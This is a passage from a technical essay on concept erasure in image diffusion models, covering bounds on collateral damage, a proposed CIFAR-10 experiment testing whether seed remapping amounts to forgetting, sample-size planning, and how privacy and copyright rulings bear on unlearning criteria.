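$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

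where $L$ is the fastest rate at which a concept's probability can change as the activation moves. Roughly, the argument is that a prompt in the horse region must go from producing a horse to almost never producing one. This takes a movement of at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, and a share $\kappa$ of the region also serves other animals, whose activations have to move too.

The bound may be weak in practice. If a model reliably draws a horse for one prompt and a donkey for another whose activation is a distance $\delta$ away, then $L$ is at least $1/\delta$. The bound is then at most $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta$, which is less than $\delta$. A donkey prompt's activation can also move without ruining the picture, because $L$ sets only a maximum on how much a movement can change it.

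The measurements are therefore more persuasive than the theorem. Wang and colleagues tested thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found none that both erased the target concept strongly and preserved neighbouring concepts well. Averaged over five targets, indirect prompts, such as a jockey at a racetrack for a horse, recovered the target only 3.5% of the time after erasure with STEREO. But STEREO scored 18.0 out of 100 for preserving neighbours. SEOT, which alters text embeddings during generation, scored 85.1 for preserving neighbours, but indirect prompts recovered the target 24.5% of the time.

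Damage also increased with estimated overlap. STEREO's neighbour score was 31.96 for castles, which had an overlap of 0.27, but only 1.81 for dogs, which had an overlap of 0.89. The same pattern appeared in SDXL.

However, the listed neighbours of "dog" are "puppy" and "labrador", and those of "horse" include "mare" and "foal". A model that has forgotten dogs *should* fail to draw puppies. For horses, "mare" alone gives an overlap of 0.78, and adding all the other neighbours raises it only to 0.81. If the damage scores use the same neighbours, part of the measured damage is successful erasure, and concepts with more subtypes among their neighbours will seem more entangled. Damage to donkeys and zebras, which Wang and colleagues also show, is better evidence that erasing a concept harms other concepts.

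### Whether the limit applies to seeds

The theorem concerns erasure under every prompt. It doesn't apply to remapping all the church seeds for the prompt "church" alone, because the images for all other prompts can stay the same.

Remapping church seeds under every prompt is closer to what the theorem covers, but the limit may still not apply. For example, a classifier could check each finished picture and replace any church with a barn. Every church seed would then produce a barn, while all other pictures and all activations inside the network would stay the same. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its smoothness assumption fails when the same activation has very different chances of producing a church before and after the change.

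So complete remapping is still possible when concepts overlap, but it is difficult for a method that smoothly changes the network's internal activations, as fine-tuning usually does. An external filter avoids this problem but leaves the network unchanged, and Kong and Chaudhuri reject such filters partly because anyone who receives the model can leave the filter out.

The definition of activation regions also assumes that activation depends only on the prompt, when it also depends on the half-finished picture. "An animal in a field" might produce a horse from one seed and a donkey from another. A method that worked seed by seed could, in principle, change the horse and keep the donkey, even though the prompt belongs to both regions. It would then harm only pictures near the boundary, such as the barn with a steeple.

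### From redirected seeds to unseen ones

The source of the training seeds seems to affect how far redirection spreads more than their number does. Moon and colleagues kept drawing training seeds from the generator's whole distribution, and the feature became rarer for new random seeds too. Adaptive Noise Sampling likewise made nudity rarer for new random seeds in a diffusion model. In both cases, the training seeds produced many different pictures of the concept, much like those users would get.

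The 1,000 garbage-truck seeds are a different kind of sample because they all lead to nearly the same picture. The closest case is the flow that forgot one photograph and left other photographs of the same person almost untouched. If diffusion models behave similarly, remapping those 1,000 seeds would mostly affect that one picture, and adding another thousand like them would help little. Seeds that produce a thousand different trucks would be more promising.

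The experiment with 15 photographs suggests that variety helps but doesn't guarantee broad forgetting. Seo and colleagues used only one photograph and got a larger effect on unseen ones, perhaps because photographs of the same person lie close together in their generator's code space. Churches vary far more than photographs of one face, so the seeds for a few churches may be a poor guide to the seeds for the rest.

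Redirecting a broad sample of seeds can therefore be enough, or nearly enough, to meet the output criterion. None of these experiments supports the stronger claim that it meets the seed criterion. In the one search of an altered GAN, 5.54% of the adjusted seeds produced bangs, whether or not they were old seeds that had survived.

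## How to test whether remapping is sufficient or necessary

Nobody seems to have compared a remapped diffusion model with one that never learned the concept. Rusanovsky and colleagues left their two questions for future work, and both can be turned into predictions that an experiment could prove wrong.

### What would refute each claim

Removing likely seeds is *necessary* for forgetting only if no model can lack a concept and still have likely seeds for it, so one counterexample would refute the claim. The obvious model to test is a control retrained from scratch without the concept, because it has nothing to forget. If a search finds ordinary-looking seeds from which the control generates good pictures of the concept, removing such seeds isn't necessary. If the search finds none, the claim hasn't been refuted, but some other way of forgetting might still leave likely seeds behind.

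A defender of the seed criterion could reject the control, because Rusanovsky and colleagues' definition of memory also covers generalisation. Under that definition, a control with likely seeds for airplanes would count as remembering airplanes even though it was never trained on them. Experiments can't refute this definition, but accepting it means accepting that retraining from scratch may not count as forgetting.

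The weaker claim, that erasure must redirect most of the old seeds, needs no experiment. Let $S$ be the set of seeds that produce the concept in the original model and $S'$ the corresponding set in the altered one, for the same prompt and sampler. The seeds that work in both can't be more probable than $S'$ as a whole, so the share of the old seeds that survives is at most

$$\frac{P(S\cap S')}{P(S)}\le\frac{P(S')}{P(S)}$$

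If erasure lowers the probability of generating the concept from 25% to 0.5%, at least 98% of the seeds that used to produce it, weighted by probability, must now produce something else. The experiment is needed to test the stronger claim that forgetting must leave no likely seed that produces the concept, whether or not that seed produced it before.

The *sufficiency* claim is that redirecting every seed found for a set of images of a concept is enough to make a model forget the concept. Evidence would count against this claim if the concept still appeared from the old seeds of images outside the set, from new random seeds, or with another prompt or sampler. So would evidence that the model can relearn the concept with far less training than a model that never learned it would need.

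In each case the fair baseline is the control, not zero. When Kong and Chaudhuri retrained a GAN without airplanes, a classifier still labelled 6.2% of the GAN's pictures as airplanes. A remapped model with the same rate would have done as well as retraining.

Passing the tests would also prove less than failing them. A pass would support the claim that remapping is sufficient, but only for one method of choosing and redirecting seeds, and only under the conditions tested.

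### Four models of small pictures

The proposed design below uses CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in Kong and Chaudhuri's experiment, which has 5,000 training pictures and 1,000 test pictures in each of ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. A diffusion model can work on these values directly, so the design needs no autoencoder, which could bring in knowledge of the missing class.

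The control is trained without airplanes. During training, about half the pictures are labeled with their class, such as "ship", about a tenth have no label, and the rest are labeled "vehicle" or "animal". The control never sees the word "airplane", so its output for that word would be uninformative, but it does learn "vehicle" from cars, ships and trucks. It can therefore be compared with the original model on "vehicle" prompts, where the original should draw an airplane about a quarter of the time, and on empty prompts, where it should draw one about a tenth of the time.

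The experiment needs four models:

1. **Original.** Train a diffusion model on all ten classes.
2. **Retrained control.** Train the same network from scratch, for the same number of updates, on the nine other classes.
3. **Conventionally erased.** Apply ESD to the original model, with "airplane" as its target.
4. **Seed-remapped.** Take 2,500 of the training airplanes, find a seed for each in the original model, and fine-tune a copy of that model until those seeds produce ships.

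Remapping is the unfamiliar part, but deterministic sampling makes it fairly simple to specify. Start the original model from a listed seed with the prompt "ship" and record the noisy pictures $\tilde z_t$ it passes through on the way to a finished ship. Then train the copy to make the same noise estimates at those points when it receives the prompt $c$ under which the seed used to give an airplane:

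$$\mathcal L_{\text{remap}}=\mathbb E_{\tilde z_t,\,t}\,\big\lVert\epsilon_{\theta'}(\tilde z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(\tilde z_t,t,\text{“ship”})\big\rVert^2$$

Both models start from the same seed, and each DDIM step depends only on the current latent and the noise estimate, so if the loss reaches zero at every step, the copy follows the recorded path and produces the same ship. A second term keeps the copy close to the original on random seeds that don't produce airplanes. It leaves out random seeds that do, so that it neither preserves nor suppresses the airplanes outside the list.

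The remapping covers the prompt "airplane" and the empty prompt, each with its own list of seeds. Training does not include the prompt "vehicle", so it can serve as the unseen prompt.

The experimenter first has to check that the listed seeds produce ships. If many still produce airplanes, the remapping has failed, and the model cannot be used to test whether successful remapping is sufficient.

Comparing the remapped model with a sham version would make the result easier to interpret. The sham is trained for just as long, but each listed seed is assigned the airplane it already produced. Any change in the sham comes from the extra training, not from redirection.

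The other test is to vary the list while keeping its length at 2,500. One list could come from slightly altered copies of a single airplane, another from 2,500 different airplanes, and a third from random draws that happened to produce airplanes. Collecting the third list with an empty prompt would take about 25,000 draws. Earlier experiments on faces and nudity suggest that variety matters more than number, and comparing three lists of equal length would test that directly.

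### What to measure

The first measurements concern seeds. The test set contains 1,000 airplane images that none of the four models has trained on. The experimenter sets 200 aside for relearning and inverts the other 800 in each model, using the empty prompt. Repeating the procedure on ships and birds shows what inversion yields for classes that all four models have learned.

For a seed of 3,072 numbers, the negative log-likelihood of random draws averages about 4,359, with a standard deviation of about 39. The lengths of 99% of random seeds fall between about 53.6 and 57.2. The experimenter should choose such a range and a minimum reconstruction quality in advance, because otherwise it is too easy to define "likely" after seeing the results.

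The experimenter should also measure correlations between neighbouring numbers in each seed. Inversion can leave these correlations in seeds of any class, so the experimenter should compare airplane seeds with seeds inverted from equally smooth pictures of ships and birds.

The next step is to measure separability by training a linear classifier in each model to distinguish airplane seeds from the seeds of other classes, then testing it on seeds it hasn't seen. The original model, which has learned both airplanes and birds, provides the comparison missing from Zhu and colleagues' dog-face experiment. If the classifier is right 95% of the time in the original and 96% in the control, it is detecting airplane seeds, not whether the model has failed to learn airplanes.

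The old seeds also need a direct test, in which the experimenter runs seeds found in the original model through the other three models. These should include seeds from the 2,500 training airplanes outside the list.

Each model generates pictures from fresh random seeds, first with the deterministic sampler and then with the noisy one. A classifier counts the airplanes, and it should be a different classifier from the one that selected seeds for remapping. People should check a sample of the pictures it flags. Each model's count comes with a confidence bound.

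Relearning takes more care, because a damaged model may learn everything slowly. The experimenter trains every model on the 200 reserved airplanes and, separately, on 200 bicycles from the related CIFAR-100 collection, which none of the models has seen. Both get new labels, so no model has to overcome what erasure did to the word "airplane". Let $T$ be the number of updates before a classifier recognises the new subject in half the model's pictures. A model's head start is

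$$A=\frac{T_{\text{control}}(\text{airplane})\,/\,T_{\text{control}}(\text{bicycle})}{T_{\text{model}}(\text{airplane})\,/\,T_{\text{model}}(\text{bicycle})}$$

Suppose the control needs 400 updates for either subject, and a remapped model needs 500 for bicycles but only 50 for airplanes. The remapped model has a head start of 10, even though it learns bicycles more slowly than the control. A value near 1 would mean it has no special advantage with airplanes. Comparing control models from separate training runs shows how much the value differs from 1 by chance.

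Finally, the experimenter measures damage by checking how well each model still draws the other nine classes, with separate figures for birds and ships, which probably suffer most.

### The result each position predicts

The table sets out five positions. A dash means that the position makes no prediction.

| Position | Seeds for airplanes in the retrained control | Random seeds in the remapped model | "Vehicle" prompt and noisy sampler in the remapped model | Relearning by the remapped model |
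|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting requires removing every likely seed | Few or none that look ordinary | – | – | – |
| Likely seeds exist whether or not a model learned the concept | About as many ordinary ones as in the original | – | – | – |
| Redirecting a list affects little beyond the list | – | Airplanes nearly as common as before | Nearly as common as before | Much faster than the control |
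| Redirecting a list suppresses the output but leaves the ability | – | At or below the control's rate | Possibly above the control's rate | Much faster than the control |
| Redirecting a list is sufficient for forgetting | – | At or below the control's rate | At or below the control's rate | About as slow as the control |

The second position seems most likely to hold for the control, since the dog-face model reproduced churches from seeds of fairly ordinary length. The other results are harder to predict, but fast relearning seems likely with any of the lists, because the remapped model starts from weights trained on airplanes and the remapping loss doesn't require the network to lose what it learned about wings.

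The conventionally erased model shows whether remapping achieves anything that ESD doesn't. It also tests the seed measurements. If all four models have equally likely airplane seeds and reproduce airplanes equally well, those measurements can't detect memory.

Existing studies have covered parts of this. In GANs, Kong and Chaudhuri included the retrained control, and Moon and colleagues examined the remapping. In diffusion models, Weng and colleagues examined the old seeds, and Polowczyk and colleagues examined relearning. None of these studies applied all the measurements to the same concept, and the diffusion studies lack the retrained control.

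A small model is also an imperfect stand-in for Stable Diffusion, because airplanes make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, while churches are a tiny part of what Stable Diffusion learned. A result on necessity would probably still apply, since a larger model should more easily reproduce things it never learned. A finding that remapping was sufficient would be less safe to generalize. 2,500 airplanes may cover most of what a model with only ten classes learned about airplanes, but no list of that length would cover what Stable Diffusion learned about churches.

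### How many pictures and how many models

Suppose the experimenter wants to show that the remapped model draws airplanes no more often than the control does, give or take a margin $\delta$. For a 5% risk of passing a model that exceeds the control by the full margin, and a 90% chance of passing one that merely equals it, the number of pictures from each model is about

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\;2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

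where $p$ is the control's rate. Kong and Chaudhuri's 6.2% is the best available guess for airplanes, though it came from a different kind of generator. With a margin of one percentage point, $n$ is about 10,000. If the control's rate were 0.14%, the lowest that they found for any retrained class, a margin of a whole point would be far too generous. A margin of 0.1 points would need about 24,000 pictures. A small model can generate either number easily. Since all the pictures in a comparison share one prompt and have independent seeds, they also count in full.

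But those pictures compare only two particular networks. Train the control again from different starting weights and its rate will change, perhaps by more than the margin. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the rate between training runs, assumed equal for both kinds of model. The number of models needed of each kind is about

$$R=\frac{2\,(t_1+t_2)^2}{\delta^2}\left[\tau^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right]$$

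Here $t_1$ and $t_2$ are slightly larger than the 1.645 and 1.282 they replace, because the spread is estimated from a few runs. With 10,000 pictures per model, the sampling term contributes a standard deviation of 0.24 points. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, a margin of one point requires about 19 models of each kind, and a margin of two points requires about six. More pictures would hardly reduce the 19. If the standard deviation between runs is only 0.3 points, four models of each kind are enough for the one-point margin.

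The experimenter should train two or three controls and see how much they differ before setting the margin. Six runs would require training twelve models from scratch, six originals and six controls. The erased and remapped models are shorter fine-tuning jobs that start from the originals.

The seed searches need fewer pictures. If the control reproduces 95% of the 800 test airplanes from ordinary seeds, the margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points. That is precise enough, because a rate near 95% would clearly refute the necessity claim.

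### Who supplies the seed

How rare an airplane has to be depends on who will use the model, and above all on who chooses the seed, so none of these numbers determines it.

A hosted service usually draws the seed itself and shows users only the picture, so the test should measure how often the concept appears across the prompts that people type. If one picture in a million shows the concept, a service that makes ten million pictures a day would show it about ten times a day. That may be tolerable if the concept is churches, but not if it is a real person.

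Some services let users set the integer that starts the random-number generator, which gives them much less freedom than choosing the seed itself. A 32-bit integer selects one of about 4.3 billion seeds, all of them ordinary random draws. If the concept probability for a prompt is one in a trillion, the chance that any of those seeds produces the concept is about 0.4%. If it is one in a million, about 4,300 of them would produce it, and a user who finds one can share the integer. A rate that seems negligible for a single user may therefore be too high for a service whose users share their settings.

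Some services accept a starting picture from the user and add noise to it. The picture then determines part of what the seed otherwise would, so a test that uses only random seeds doesn't cover this way of producing the concept.

Someone with the weights can choose the seed and change the prompt, the sampler or the weights themselves. If the control also has likely airplane seeds, the seed criterion would require more protection from the erased model than a model that never learned airplanes provides. Published weights are better judged by comparing how much the erased model and the control help someone who wants pictures of the concept. Relearning speed measures part of that help.

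### What law and policy ask for

The purpose may also be legal, and legal standards don't exactly match either criterion. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish two goals that people often confuse: removing the effect of particular information from a model's parameters, and suppressing that information in the model's outputs. They argue that unlearning is not a general-purpose way to achieve the aims of law and policy for generative models, because a method that serves one goal needn't serve the other.

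Suppression corresponds closely to the output criterion. A retrained control is a better test for removal than the seed criterion, because the goal of removal is the state the model would have been in without the information. Kong and Chaudhuri's retrained GAN seems to show removal without complete suppression, since 6.2% of its outputs appear to be airplanes.

Under European privacy law, whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could get that data out of it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains in Opinion 28/2024 that regulators must judge this case by case (EDPB, 2024). According to Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, the likelihood of extracting the personal data from the model, directly or probabilistically,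 and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries must both be insignificant.

The part about queries is close to the output criterion, with "insignificant" as the threshold. The part about extraction sounds closer to the seed criterion, especially since IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* lists model inversion among the attacks a developer must rule out. But in privacy research, model inversion usually means reconstructing training data that the attacker doesn't have. In research on forgetting in image generators, inversion starts with the picture and looks for a seed that produces it. Because the searcher already has the picture, a surviving seed is weak evidence of extraction under the EDPB's test. A recognisable training photograph generated from random seeds would be much stronger evidence.

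Two courts ruled within a week of each other on whether a model is itself a copy under copyright law, and they reached different answers. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London considered Stable Diffusion, the model family used in most of the erasure experiments. Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP* explains that, under the judge's test, an infringing copy must at some time have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work. She found that Stable Diffusion never had. IRIS Merlin, a European legal newsletter, quotes her description of the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training.

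On that reasoning, finding a seed for a photograph shouldn't make the weights a copy of it. A smooth generator with an exact sampler has a seed for every possible latent, so if having a seed for an image counted as storing it, even an untrained network would infringe the copyright in every copyrighted photograph.

The same case also contains an example of suppression. Getty dropped its claim about the pictures Stable Diffusion produced at the end of the trial. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* reports that Getty said it did so because Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question. The article expresses doubt that blocking a limited number of prompts was much of a victory. Blocking removes those prompts from the average used to calculate concept probability and leaves the others unchanged.

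The storage ruling may be overturned. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge allowed Getty to appeal on this point, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* described Getty in 2026 as about to ask the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable.

The Munich Regional Court took another view when GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court held memorised lyrics to be reproductions both in the model and in its answers to users. According to the law firm CMS, it was enough that the model could render the lyrics recognisably when prompted, even though they existed only as probability values spread over many parameters. This is a first-instance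 judgment about language models, so applying it to image generators takes some guesswork.

If a court did apply it, the output criterion might not be enough. A filter can stop an image from reaching users while the model can still produce it, and the Munich court treated the copy inside the model separately. But the evidence for that copy came from the model's responses to prompts, not from a search for inputs that would reproduce a given set of lyrics. For an image generator, the closest equivalent would be a training picture that the model produces from ordinary prompts and random seeds more often than a control model trained without that picture does.

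Liability for outputs may also grow, whatever courts decide about weights. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini assistant gives answers that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion doesn't bind the court, but if the judges follow it, developers would have good reason to measure how often protected material appears in ordinary use. The relevant quantity would then be concept probability, which seeds that no one will ever draw don't affect in practice.
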